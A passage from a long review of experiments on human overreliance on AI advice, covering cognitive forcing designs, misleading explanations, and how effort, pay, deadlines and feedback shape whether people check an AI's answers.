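When the AI's advice about a meal was wrong, people with ordinary explanations found the main carbohydrate source 8% of the time, compared with about half the time for people working alone. Cognitive forcing raised the 8% to 27%, which recovers a little under half of the lost accuracy. Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% for the choice of ingredient. For the whole swap it fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance, although people did choose the best swap more often.

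### What the average hides

Across all the meals, people found the carbohydrate source 56% of the time with ordinary explanations and 57% with forcing. The AI was right about three quarters of the meals, so these averages mostly reflect those meals. A researcher who reported only the averages would conclude that forcing had no effect.

The published figures also give a rough estimate of what happened when the AI was right. If *x* is accuracy on those meals, then with ordinary explanations

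0.56 = 0.75*x* + 0.25 × 0.08

which makes *x* about 72%. The same sum for forcing gives about 67%. So forcing gained 19 points on a quarter of the meals and lost about 5 points on the other three quarters, and the two nearly cancelled. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, likewise note that forcing reduced reliance on the AI's correct predictions as well as its incorrect ones. Had the AI been right more than about 80% of the time, and had people behaved the same way, ordinary explanations would have had the better average.

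Two designs can therefore have the same average accuracy even though participants check the AI's answers far more with one of them. The risk is higher when the AI is accurate, because the cases it gets wrong make up a small part of the score. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers avoids the problem and takes almost no extra work.

It is less clear whether the forced participants examined the advice more closely or just used it less. In the on-request design, participants who never pressed the button to see the advice couldn't be misled by it, and the published results don't separate them from those who did. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly from one another, and a difference might have helped show which explanation is right.

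With forcing, participants must have been somewhat selective, rejecting bad advice more readily than good. If forcing had made some people ignore the AI altogether and left the rest unchanged, about 46% would have had to ignore it to raise accuracy on the wrong-advice meals from 8% to 27%. People without AI found the source in only about 40% of the meals the AI got right, so accuracy on those meals would then have dropped to about 57%, but it dropped only to about 67%. Their selectivity doesn't prove that participants studied the explanations, because people who asked for advice only when they were stuck would also look selective.

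Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task can be seen as a strong form of cognitive forcing. If so, evaluations that use proxy tasks will tend to make people look better at catching errors than they are with an ordinary interface.

### Who liked the designs and who gained from them

After each set of meals, participants rated how much they trusted the AI and whether they would like to use the system often. Both ratings correlated negatively with performance on the meals the AI got wrong. Participants found the carbohydrate source in those meals more often when they had rated the task as harder.

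Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between designs that people like and designs that protect them. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, also reports Buçinca as saying that participants disliked the forcing designs. But the average ratings were close. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.78 with ordinary explanations and 3.62 with forcing, and their trust at 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was statistically significant, though people found the forcing designs more complex. Some of the correlation probably comes from differences between people, because someone who trusts an AI will accept more of its mistakes whichever interface they use.

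The experiment also measured need for cognition, with a four-item questionnaire. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants at the median and compared what each half gained on the meals the AI got wrong:

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best swap: ordinary, forcing | 2%, 11% | 3%, 6% |
| Found the carbohydrate source: ordinary, forcing | 8%, 29% | 9%, 26% |
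| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested: ordinary, forcing | 77%, 57% | 50%, 37% |

They conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking, and could therefore widen the gap between them and everyone else. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites this finding as a reason to study need for cognition when adapting AI support to individuals. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The gap appears in the whole swap, where only the high group's gain was statistically significant, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the carbohydrate source. A significant result in only one group also doesn't establish that the groups differ. Going by the published standard errors, the difference between the two gains in the top row could easily be chance.

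The bottom row shows that, with ordinary explanations, people high in need for cognition followed the AI's wrong suggestion more often than people low in it, yet did much better at the task overall. The low group made more mistakes of their own, choosing an ingredient that was neither the right one nor the AI's 38% of the time, against 16% for the high group. A low rate of overreliance is therefore not always a sign of careful checking, because people can also avoid overreliance by making a different mistake from the AI's.

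People high in need for cognition seemed to gain most from the forcing designs, but they trusted and liked them significantly less than the ordinary ones. Perhaps they felt they were already thinking enough. The half of participants low in need for cognition rated the two kinds of design about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this group might both benefit from stricter forcing and accept it.

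It is uncertain whether forcing works outside the meal task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, especially among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, which examines the roles people give language models when making decisions, cites work in which forcing made people defer to automation more. It also mentions doctors who get so many alerts that they stop heeding them. Forcing prompts may similarly stop making people think after repeated use.

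### Explanations with something missing

A designer can also force people to think without delaying the advice, by leaving out part of the explanation so that they have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this with two tasks in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network of points joined by lines, each marked with its length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both tasks, the AI suggested a solution and gave no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

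Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This suggests that overreliance doesn't happen only because complete explanations let people stop thinking. Full explanations probably did better because a full explanation of a route is easy to use. The reader can add up the lengths, try another route and see which is shorter. Someone with half the explanation has to do more of this work, which some people won't do.

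Partial explanations may still have prompted more checking, since overreliance also depends on how many errors people find when they check. But the result shows that a design meant to make people think can protect them less from overreliance than one that gives them better information.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the meal experiment, where people with ordinary explanations caught almost none of the AI's errors. That experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so we don't know whether the explanations helped or hurt compared with advice alone. De Jong and colleagues also found that people high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations and performed better. They stress that researchers need to test the effect of explanations at different levels of task difficulty, which they often neglect to do.

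### Plans and drafts from language models

A long document takes longer to check than a single ingredient or route. Language models often write a plan before they produce a long document, which in principle lets the user catch a misunderstanding early, but people can skim the plan too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing people to think about the plan would help, using 214 participants and five writing tasks.

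For each task, participants read the source material, a plan and the finished draft, all prepared in advance so that everyone judged the same text. The researchers had planted errors in three of the five plans and carried them through to the drafts. The plan for analysing product reviews contained a wrong step, the plan for reorganising council minutes left out a necessary step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were to use, completed a forcing exercise if their group had one, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted feedback that accepted work containing an error as overreliance.

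One group chose at least one step in the plan and identified an assumption the AI might have made. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only pressed a button to continue.

The group that looked for assumptions had the lowest overreliance and the what-if group had the highest, a statistically significant difference. Neither differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions exercise the most effective at reducing overreliance, but designers most need to know whether it works better than no exercise, and the study doesn't establish that. People who looked for assumptions were more likely than the control group to change their readiness ratings, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for differences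 between participants, and the changes weren't necessarily improvements.

An appendix makes the accuracy results harder to interpret. After adjustment for the task and participants' characteristics, the estimated accuracy is 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group that did both exercises, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group, the reverse of the order in the unadjusted results. In the adjusted model, participants also do better on the tasks with planted errors, but in the unadjusted results they do worse. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, but the paper labels the figures as accuracy and describes them as consistent with the unadjusted results. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence for either exercise.

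The control group may also have been unusually careful. Its members had to rate every draft twice and write feedback on it, and the researchers had told everyone that good feedback could earn a bonus. These conditions were already a fairly strong form of cognitive forcing. Someone who gets a draft from a chatbot at work has none of these duties, so the exercises might make more difference in ordinary use than they did in this study. Alternatively, people might just click through them.

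In interviews, another 12 people tried the two exercises separately and also worked without one, thinking aloud throughout. Five had gone to the draft first, and others had consulted the plan only occasionally. With the exercises, people returned to plan steps they had passed over, and often to the source material. One participant skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it but, when asked about assumptions, noticed that the AI had assumed access to information the source material did not contain. This is the study's most direct sign that the exercises increased engagement, though talking to a researcher may have contributed.

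How helpful people found the exercises again matched their performance poorly. In the online experiment, the group that did both exercises rated them more helpful than either single-exercise group, but showed no significant reduction in overreliance. The paper also emphasises that users found the what-if exercise more helpful than the assumptions exercise, but that difference was not significant. In the interviews, six people preferred the assumptions exercise and four preferred the what-if exercise.

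### Careful readers can be misled too

Cognitive forcing is based on the assumption that people make mistakes because they don't think enough about what the AI shows them, but reading an explanation attentively can leave them with a worse understanding. For example, an app might correctly identify a mushroom as edible but give the wrong reason, such as the colour of its cap. The user can safely eat that mushroom without reading the explanation, but reading it could teach them a rule that leads them to eat a poisonous one later.

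In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility by asking 160 people, divided equally between four conditions, to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group had no AI. The other three groups received AI advice that was always right, with either no explanation, a correct explanation or an incorrect one. The incorrect explanations pointed to features visible in the photograph but gave reasons that belonged to a different style. Everyone then classified six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words, which the researchers scored for correct reasoning.

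| | No AI | Advice only | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the AI present | 61% | 88% | 93% | 86% |
| Accuracy afterwards, without AI | 51% | 65% | 73% | 63% |
| Reasoning score | 57% | 62% | 60% | 55% |

While the AI was present, people given incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate than people given correct ones. Their reasoning scores were also significantly lower than those of people given advice alone. Anyone who ignored the explanations would have been in much the same position as someone given only advice, so the lower reasoning scores imply that at least some participants read the false explanations and absorbed part of them.

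However, the effects were modest, and accuracy with incorrect explanations was not significantly lower than with advice alone. The drop from 73% to 63% in people's accuracy afterwards was not statistically significant either, although the paper's abstract reports that incorrect explanations impaired their ability to do the task. People who had read incorrect explanations still improved on their scores from before the AI's help. They may have learned the styles by seeing correctly labelled buildings, despite the incorrect explanations beneath them.

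In the checking-rate model, these false explanations affect *k*, the chance that someone who checks a right answer keeps it. The AI was never wrong, so rejecting its advice was always a mistake. Forcing people to study such explanations would have made them more engaged but probably less accurate.

Explanations can also mislead by making a system seem more competent than it is. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw which features of the car had most influenced the AI's estimate. The researchers had tampered with the AI's inputs, so it was right only half the time. They counted how often people abandoned their own correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

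People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent, meaning that they felt they could see how it reached its recommendations. The researchers then estimated how this feeling was related to wrong switches:

- Directly, greater perceived transparency went with fewer wrong switches (−0.26).
- It also went with greater belief in the AI's competence, and through that with more wrong switches (+0.21).
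- It went with assigning more responsibility to the AI, and through that with more wrong switches as well (+0.22).

The total is +0.17, so people who found the AI more transparent made more wrong switches overall. On this account, an explanation can both help someone judge the advice and make them more willing to defer to it.

The experiment assigned explanations at random, but not the beliefs that supposedly followed from them. Participants answered the questions about competence and responsibility after the 12 cars, and someone who had just followed the AI several times might well call it competent to make sense of their own behaviour. Explanations correlated only weakly with wrong switches (0.11), which could be chance with 200 people. The study also didn't measure how closely participants read the explanations. A chart beside a recommendation can make an AI look competent to someone who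 has only glanced at it, so trust could rise whether or not users were paying attention.

Matschak and colleagues recommend cognitive forcing as one safeguard, in particular asking people to record an independent judgment before they see the explanation. Answering first doesn't fully protect people from a persuasive mistake, though. Their own participants had to give an initial judgment so that the researchers could count wrong switches, and they still abandoned a right answer for about one car in twelve on average.

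Inattention better explains the meal results. The forcing designs used the same kind of explanation as the ordinary ones, so the content of the explanations can't account for the fall in overreliance from 64% to 48%. Inattention explains less well the lower reasoning scores in the architecture experiment, where people had to take in the false explanations to learn from them. The mistakes that remain under forcing fit either view, since a participant can think about something else during a 30-second wait, or can compare the AI's list with the photograph and still miss the rice.

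An experiment could test whether people make mistakes mainly because they pay too little attention to explanations or because the explanations mislead them. It would pair correct and incorrect explanations with both right and wrong advice, and randomly assign some participants to study the explanations before answering. If inattention is the main problem, required study should help people reject wrong advice. If the explanations mislead, required study should do the most harm when the advice is right but the reasons given are false. Someone testing a real system can already do part of this by checking whether its explanations are correct before requiring anyone to read them.

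## Experiments that vary effort, time and reward

Cognitive forcing makes people think whether or not they want to. Researchers can also let participants choose, and vary how much effort thinking takes or how much reward it brings. If people skip checks because the effort outweighs the benefit, they should check more when checking is easier or the reward is bigger.

### What a check costs

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed an account of this kind, borrowing from behavioural economics, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Someone given an AI's answer can do the task alone, check the answer or simply accept it. Each option takes some effort and has some chance of being right, and people lean towards whichever seems to give the best return, often without consciously comparing them. On this account, overreliance results from a choice rather than a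 fixed weakness of human thinking. For example, people rarely use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss.

To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose a person earns 20 cents for finding the way out of a maze, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer takes no effort and is worth 0.80 × 20 = 16 cents. People who solve the maze alone are right 90% of the time, and those who check the AI's answer are right 95% of the time, so these options are worth 18 and 19 cents before subtracting anything for effort. On a large maze, the effort of solving feels like losing 8 cents, and the effort of checking feels like losing 6.

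| Value in cents | Solve it alone | Check the AI | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 18 − 8 = 10 | 19 − 6 = 13 | **16** |
| Large maze with the AI's route drawn on it | 18 − 8 = 10 | 19 − 1 = **18** | 16 |
| Small maze | 18 − 1 = 17 | 19 − 1 = **18** | 16 |
| Large maze, reward of 60 cents | 54 − 8 = 46 | 57 − 6 = **51** | 48 |

On the large maze, the best choice is to accept the AI's answer without checking it. Drawing the AI's route on the maze makes checking easy enough to be the best choice. A drawn route would change little on the small maze, because the person would check anyway. Tripling the reward makes checking worthwhile on the large maze even without a drawn route. An explanation that took as much work to use as solving the maze would not change the first row.

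Checking beats accepting when the gain in accuracy, multiplied by the reward, is greater than the effort. Here the gain is 15 percentage points of 20 cents, so a check is worth making if it costs less than 3 cents of effort. (This assumes that checking raises accuracy, which it may not do if the AI is nearly always right.)

### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could catch the mistake. Participants first practised alone, then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. They got no feedback during the test.

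The five studies involved 731 people. The table gives the main estimates for overreliance from the studies that measured it with preregistered predictions.

| Overreliance was higher with... | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| medium mazes than small ones, no explanation | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| no explanation than a highlighted route, small mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| no explanation than a highlighted route, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
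| no explanation than a highlighted route, large mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| written directions than a highlighted route, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| written directions than a highlighted route, large mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| a 1-cent bonus than a 50-cent bonus, large mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These estimates appear to be log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, and are not percentage points. If so, 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong answer on a large maze were nearly six times as high without the highlighted route.

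The first study, with 340 people, varied task difficulty. Half did small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), and the other half did large ones (50 by 50). Without an explanation, people overrelied on the AI far more in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in large mazes. It made no clear difference in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in medium ones, where they had expected a reduction.

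The intervals for small and medium mazes both include effects as large as the one found on large mazes, so the study doesn't establish that explanations help more when a task is harder. There was also probably little overreliance for explanations to reduce on the small mazes, because the researchers had kept only those that all six people in a pretest solved.

In the second study, the researchers made the explanation harder to use. They gave 170 new participants the AI's route as a list of directions beside the maze ("left, left, up, right, down") and compared them with the 170 people from the first study who had seen the route highlighted. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with the highlighted route, and about the same as with no explanation. Both groups had the same information, so the extra work of using the directions probably caused the difference. But the researchers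 recruited the two groups at different times instead of randomly assigning people to them.

The third study was exploratory and was designed to make the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible. In one version, the highlighted route stopped where the AI went through a wall. In the other, the route turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue version accepted a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that people are unlikely to agree with an AI they know to be wrong. But only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong answers each, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could easily be several per cent. The blue line is also more a warning than an explanation. Drawing it requires knowing where the AI went wrong, and a system with that information could correct its own answer.

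In the fourth study, each of the 114 participants did half of the mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and the other half for 50 cents. They overrelied less at the higher rate. Highlighting the route had a larger effect than raising the bonus, with an estimate of 2.47 against 0.93. Experiencing both rates may have made the higher one more noticeable to participants than it would have been on its own.

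The fifth study measured how much 76 participants valued explanations. They chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation as well for fewer credits, starting at 50. This lower payment was meant to fall each time they chose the explanation and rise each time they didn't. The explanation's value was the number of credits they would give up for it after five choices. They valued a highlighted route about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions. On medium mazes 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so the 19-credit difference comes to just under 2 cents a maze.

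These values are rough. Under the paper's formula, if someone took the explanation twice in a row, the offer would fall from 50 credits to 25 and then rise to 37.5, when it should have fallen again. Participants also earned credits only for correct answers, so they may have given up credits to improve their chance of success as well as to reduce their work.

### Why earlier explanations may not have helped

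Many earlier experiments found that adding an explanation to an AI's answer did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that in those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. They point to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), in which people judged the sentiment of texts and answered questions from a law school admission test. Judging sentiment may have been so easy that an explanation saved no work, while the explanations for the law school questions may have been too complicated to help. Similarly, reading a list of ingredients may be no easier than judging a photograph of a meal.

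On this view, forcing designs work by increasing the effort needed to accept the AI's answer. Someone who has to answer first has already done much of the checking, so comparing the two answers takes little extra effort. This view also fits the route-finding experiment by de Jong and colleagues, in which full explanations were easy to check and reduced overreliance more than partial ones.

Most of the earlier experiments didn't measure the effort of checking, which weakens this reinterpretation. It is easy to say afterwards that an explanation failed because it took too much work to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues had a similar problem. Before the maze studies, they preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both early because there didn't seem to be a large effect,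 and concluded that five paragraphs were not much harder than one, since many participants reported skimming for key words. That may well be right, but an account that can explain any failure this way is hard to prove wrong. Researchers could test it more strictly by timing how long people take to do a task alone and to check an explanation, and then using those times to predict which explanations will help.

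### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In the three preregistered puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, participants chose whether to ask the AI for an answer, whereas in the maze studies the answer was always on the screen. Shaw and Nave secretly set the chatbot (GPT-4o) to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one for each of the seven puzzles, with a short justification. It was wrong about half the time.

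In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Opened the chat | n/a | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after opening the chat | n/a | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, against 65% for people without it. Some of this extra confidence was justified, because they also solved more of the puzzles, about 51% against 46%, counting right and wrong advice together. But their confidence was about 12 points higher and their accuracy only about 5. Having more puzzles with wrong advice did not significantly lower a person's confidence.

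### Deadlines

In the second experiment, all 485 participants had the chatbot except on one randomly chosen puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 52% to 39% on the puzzles with it. The deadline did not make people rely on the chatbot more. People opened the chatbot for 50% of puzzles with the deadline and 54% without, and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72% and 75%).

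Under the cost-benefit account, a deadline could either increase or reduce reliance on a chatbot. People have less time to check its answers, but asking it also takes time, and a person with 30 seconds may do better to guess.

Shaw and Nave emphasise that good advice softened the effect of the deadline. On puzzles with right advice, people who used the chatbot at least twice had an accuracy of 80% without a deadline and 71% with one. For people who used it once or never, accuracy was 52% without a deadline and 34% with one. This comparison between users is weaker evidence than the comparison between deadline conditions, because deadlines were randomly assigned but participants chose how often to use the chatbot. When the advice was wrong, the more frequent users solved only 20% of puzzles without a deadline and 12% with one.

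Deadlines are also an imprecise way to make people think less carefully. Carpenter and Munro (2022), in *Do Losses Trigger Deliberative Reasoning?*, gave about 1,200 people seven puzzles of the same kind without any AI. People with a 20-second limit solved 2.8 of them on average, compared with 3.8 for people with no limit. Yet among those who earned no bonus, the limit raised the share of tempting wrong answers by only 0.3 percentage points. That share should have risen much more if the limit had mainly made people follow their first intuition, so many may just have run out of time. Shaw and Nave counted unfinished puzzles as wrong, so the drop in accuracy they found may partly have the same cause.

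### Pay and feedback

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got no bonus and no feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
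| Solved the puzzle: chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle: chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle: no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often and followed right advice slightly more often. They had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

With the bonus and feedback, people became much better at solving the puzzles, even when the advice was wrong. But the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice, which Shaw and Nave treat as the sign of surrender, barely narrowed, from 38 points to 36. Wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without the chatbot, by 12 points without the bonus and feedback and by 19 points with them, although the increase could be due to chance.

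Because the same people got the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Other studies have tested them separately.

The fourth maze study found that pay reduced overreliance without any feedback during the test. Carpenter and Munro also varied pay without giving feedback until the end. A bonus of 25 cents per correct answer raised accuracy by 4.5 points from about 50%, but the increase was no longer significant after they accounted for each person answering seven puzzles. A penalty had a larger effect. People who started with more money and lost 25 cents for each mistake were 9 points more accurate than those with no incentive. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a similar sum plus feedback raised accuracy by 22 points on the puzzle without the chatbot. The two studies had different participants and slightly different puzzles, but the comparison suggests that much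 of the larger gain came from feedback. Learning that an obvious answer was wrong probably alerts people to the trick in later puzzles, much as a trap question does.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested pay with an AI that was nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. One of these experiments reminded them of this before every question:

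| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

With money at stake, people also asked the AI for help less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. Pay made them somewhat more careful with the AI, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Another experiment, in which the advice appeared automatically, produced much the same results.

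Feedback alone can have a large effect. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Participants who got no feedback apparently didn't learn which kind of chatbot they had, since they relied on the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

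This chatbot was meant to persuade people, not just answer a question. But the results suggest that pay gives people a reason to check the AI, while feedback helps them learn how much checking it needs. Repeating Shaw and Nave's experiment with participants assigned to pay, feedback, both or neither would allow a direct comparison.

### Is it surrender?

Shaw and Nave inferred cognitive surrender from people's answers and didn't measure scrutiny, though surrender is supposed to involve minimal scrutiny. They looked at puzzles where someone had opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as cognitive offloading, or deliberate delegation. Across the three experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender, 20% were offloading, and in the other 7% people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong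 one.

These labels don't fit the behaviour very well. A participant who reads the chatbot's justification twice and misses the mistake is counted as having surrendered, but has not done so in Shaw and Nave's sense. A participant who rejects the chatbot's answer and works out their own has not offloaded much. The experiments measured overreliance among people who chose to consult the AI.

The 79.8% rate of following wrong advice in the first experiment also covers only the puzzles where participants opened the chat. They opened it for 52.8% of the puzzles with wrong advice, so they followed that advice on about 42% of all such puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). The published figures imply that they solved at least 44% of the puzzles where they left the chat closed, about the same share as people with no chatbot.

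Some people who followed wrong advice would have given the same answer without it, because the chatbot made the mistakes the puzzles are designed to produce. In Carpenter and Munro's experiment, people with no AI, bonus or deadline gave the tempting wrong answer 32% of the time. If the people who opened the chat would have done the same, the chatbot was responsible for about 48 of the 80 percentage points. This estimate is rough, because people who find the tempting answer convincing may see no reason to ask a chatbot, or may ask it for confirmation. Recording a first answer before the chat opened would have helped to distinguish people who already had the wrong answer from those who changed their minds.

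Ability seems to matter as well as willingness to think. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow wrong advice after opening the chat. People high in need for cognition opened the chat less often. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong advice in this experiment, but they were when Shaw and Nave pooled all three. People who trusted AI more were more likely to open the chat and to follow its wrong advice.

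There seems to be no independent replication of these experiments yet. The film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues come closest. They also avoid one problem with the original experiments, because people without AI would be unlikely to make the same mistake as an AI that invents a detail about a film. Among participants with no money at stake, those without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly and those with AI 9.2%. The AI must therefore have led people to get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Confidence also rose from 30% to 76% in the experiment that measured it. These results support Shaw and Nave's broader finding that people readily accept wrong answers from an AI and feel more confident as a result.

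Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that Shaw and Nave recorded only whether people were right or wrong, not whether they would have preferred to give no answer. Someone who would have said "I don't know" and someone who would have solved the puzzle therefore both count as wrong if they follow bad advice, though the second has lost more.

### When skipping a check makes sense

Researchers disagree about whether skipping checks is a fault. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because it can be best to defer to a system that is better than you at the task. But they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as partly a strategic choice. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, so they chose questions their AI would get wrong. They argue that deferring to it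 on those questions could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

But whether a choice is sensible depends on what the person knows at the time, and participants had little reason to think that the AI was nearly always wrong. If a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10, answering makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With these stakes, participants who had the AI rated their confidence at 74% on average, so answering made sense given their confidence, and their mistake was believing the AI. Participants without AI were arguably less consistent, since their average confidence was 38% and they still answered about four questions in five.

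Shaw and Nave's chatbot was also unreliable, but someone who copied all its answers would have got about 50% right with almost no effort, while people without it in the first experiment got 46%. With the bonus and feedback, people could solve 64% of the puzzles on their own, so copying became a worse strategy, and they rejected wrong advice more often, as the cost-benefit account would predict. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they still followed it 58% of the time, perhaps because they missed the mistakes or because 20 cents wasn't enough to make them check.

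Checking becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. In the invented maze example, suppose the AI is right 98% of the time and a check raises this to 99%. The check now adds a fifth of a cent to the expected reward, so it is worth making only if it takes almost no effort. Someone who stops checking is choosing reasonably, even though they will accept every mistake the AI makes.

This reasoning has two limits. First, people need to know roughly how often the AI is wrong, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that they may not learn this without feedback. The maze participants got that feedback during practice. Second, the person who saves the effort may not be the one harmed by the mistake. A choice that makes sense for the user can then be bad overall, as when a doctor saves a minute by skipping a check and the patient gets the wrong drug.

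On balance, the evidence fits the view that people skip checks largely because of the effort and reward involved, though they often have a poor idea of how reliable the AI is. If so, making mistakes easier to find and telling people when they have accepted one would probably help more than telling them to think harder.

### Matching the conditions of ordinary use

If people respond to pay, deadlines and feedback, a study's results depend partly on them. Shaw and Nave's participants followed 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers in one condition and 58% in another, although the chatbot and puzzles were the same, so neither figure is the true rate of overreliance on that chatbot.

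Checking an AI's answers can cost participants money even in a study with no bonus. Most of the maze participants got $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, however many mazes they got right, so the sooner they finished, the sooner they could do other paid work. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a perfect check raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. With a 1-cent bonus for a correct answer, that is worth 0.2 cents, or less than a second of a participant's time. With a 50-cent bonus, it is worth 10 cents, or half a minute. Participants clearly weren't thinking only about money, since highlighted routes reduced overreliance even when there was no bonus, and a few said they enjoyed the mazes. But people may well check less when doing a dull task for a flat fee than when doing something they care about.

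Feedback differs just as much between settings. A programmer who accepts faulty code from an AI may see it fail within seconds, while someone who sends a bad cover letter may never find out why nobody replied. A study that marks every answer is a reasonable guide to how the programmer will behave, but it will probably make people look more careful than they are when writing cover letters. The AI's error rate also matters, because participants who get feedback on an AI that is wrong half the time will soon learn to be wary of it, while users of a more accurate system have little reason to.

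Researchers who want to predict ordinary use should try to match its rewards, time limits, feedback and error rate. If they can't match all of these conditions, they can vary one and measure how much the result changes. If a new explanation reduces overreliance only when participants earn 50 cents an answer, it may do little for people who earn nothing extra by checking.

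## Experiments with explanations, sources and reasoning from language models

In most of the experiments so far, people could easily tell the AI's answer from its explanation. The answer was an exit from a maze or a verdict on a meal, and the explanation was a line drawn through the maze or a list of ingredients. A language model usually gives both in one piece of prose. Someone who asks whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil gets a yes or no followed directly by population figures, perhaps with links to web pages at the end. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text that they produce before the answer and that can be much longer than the answer.

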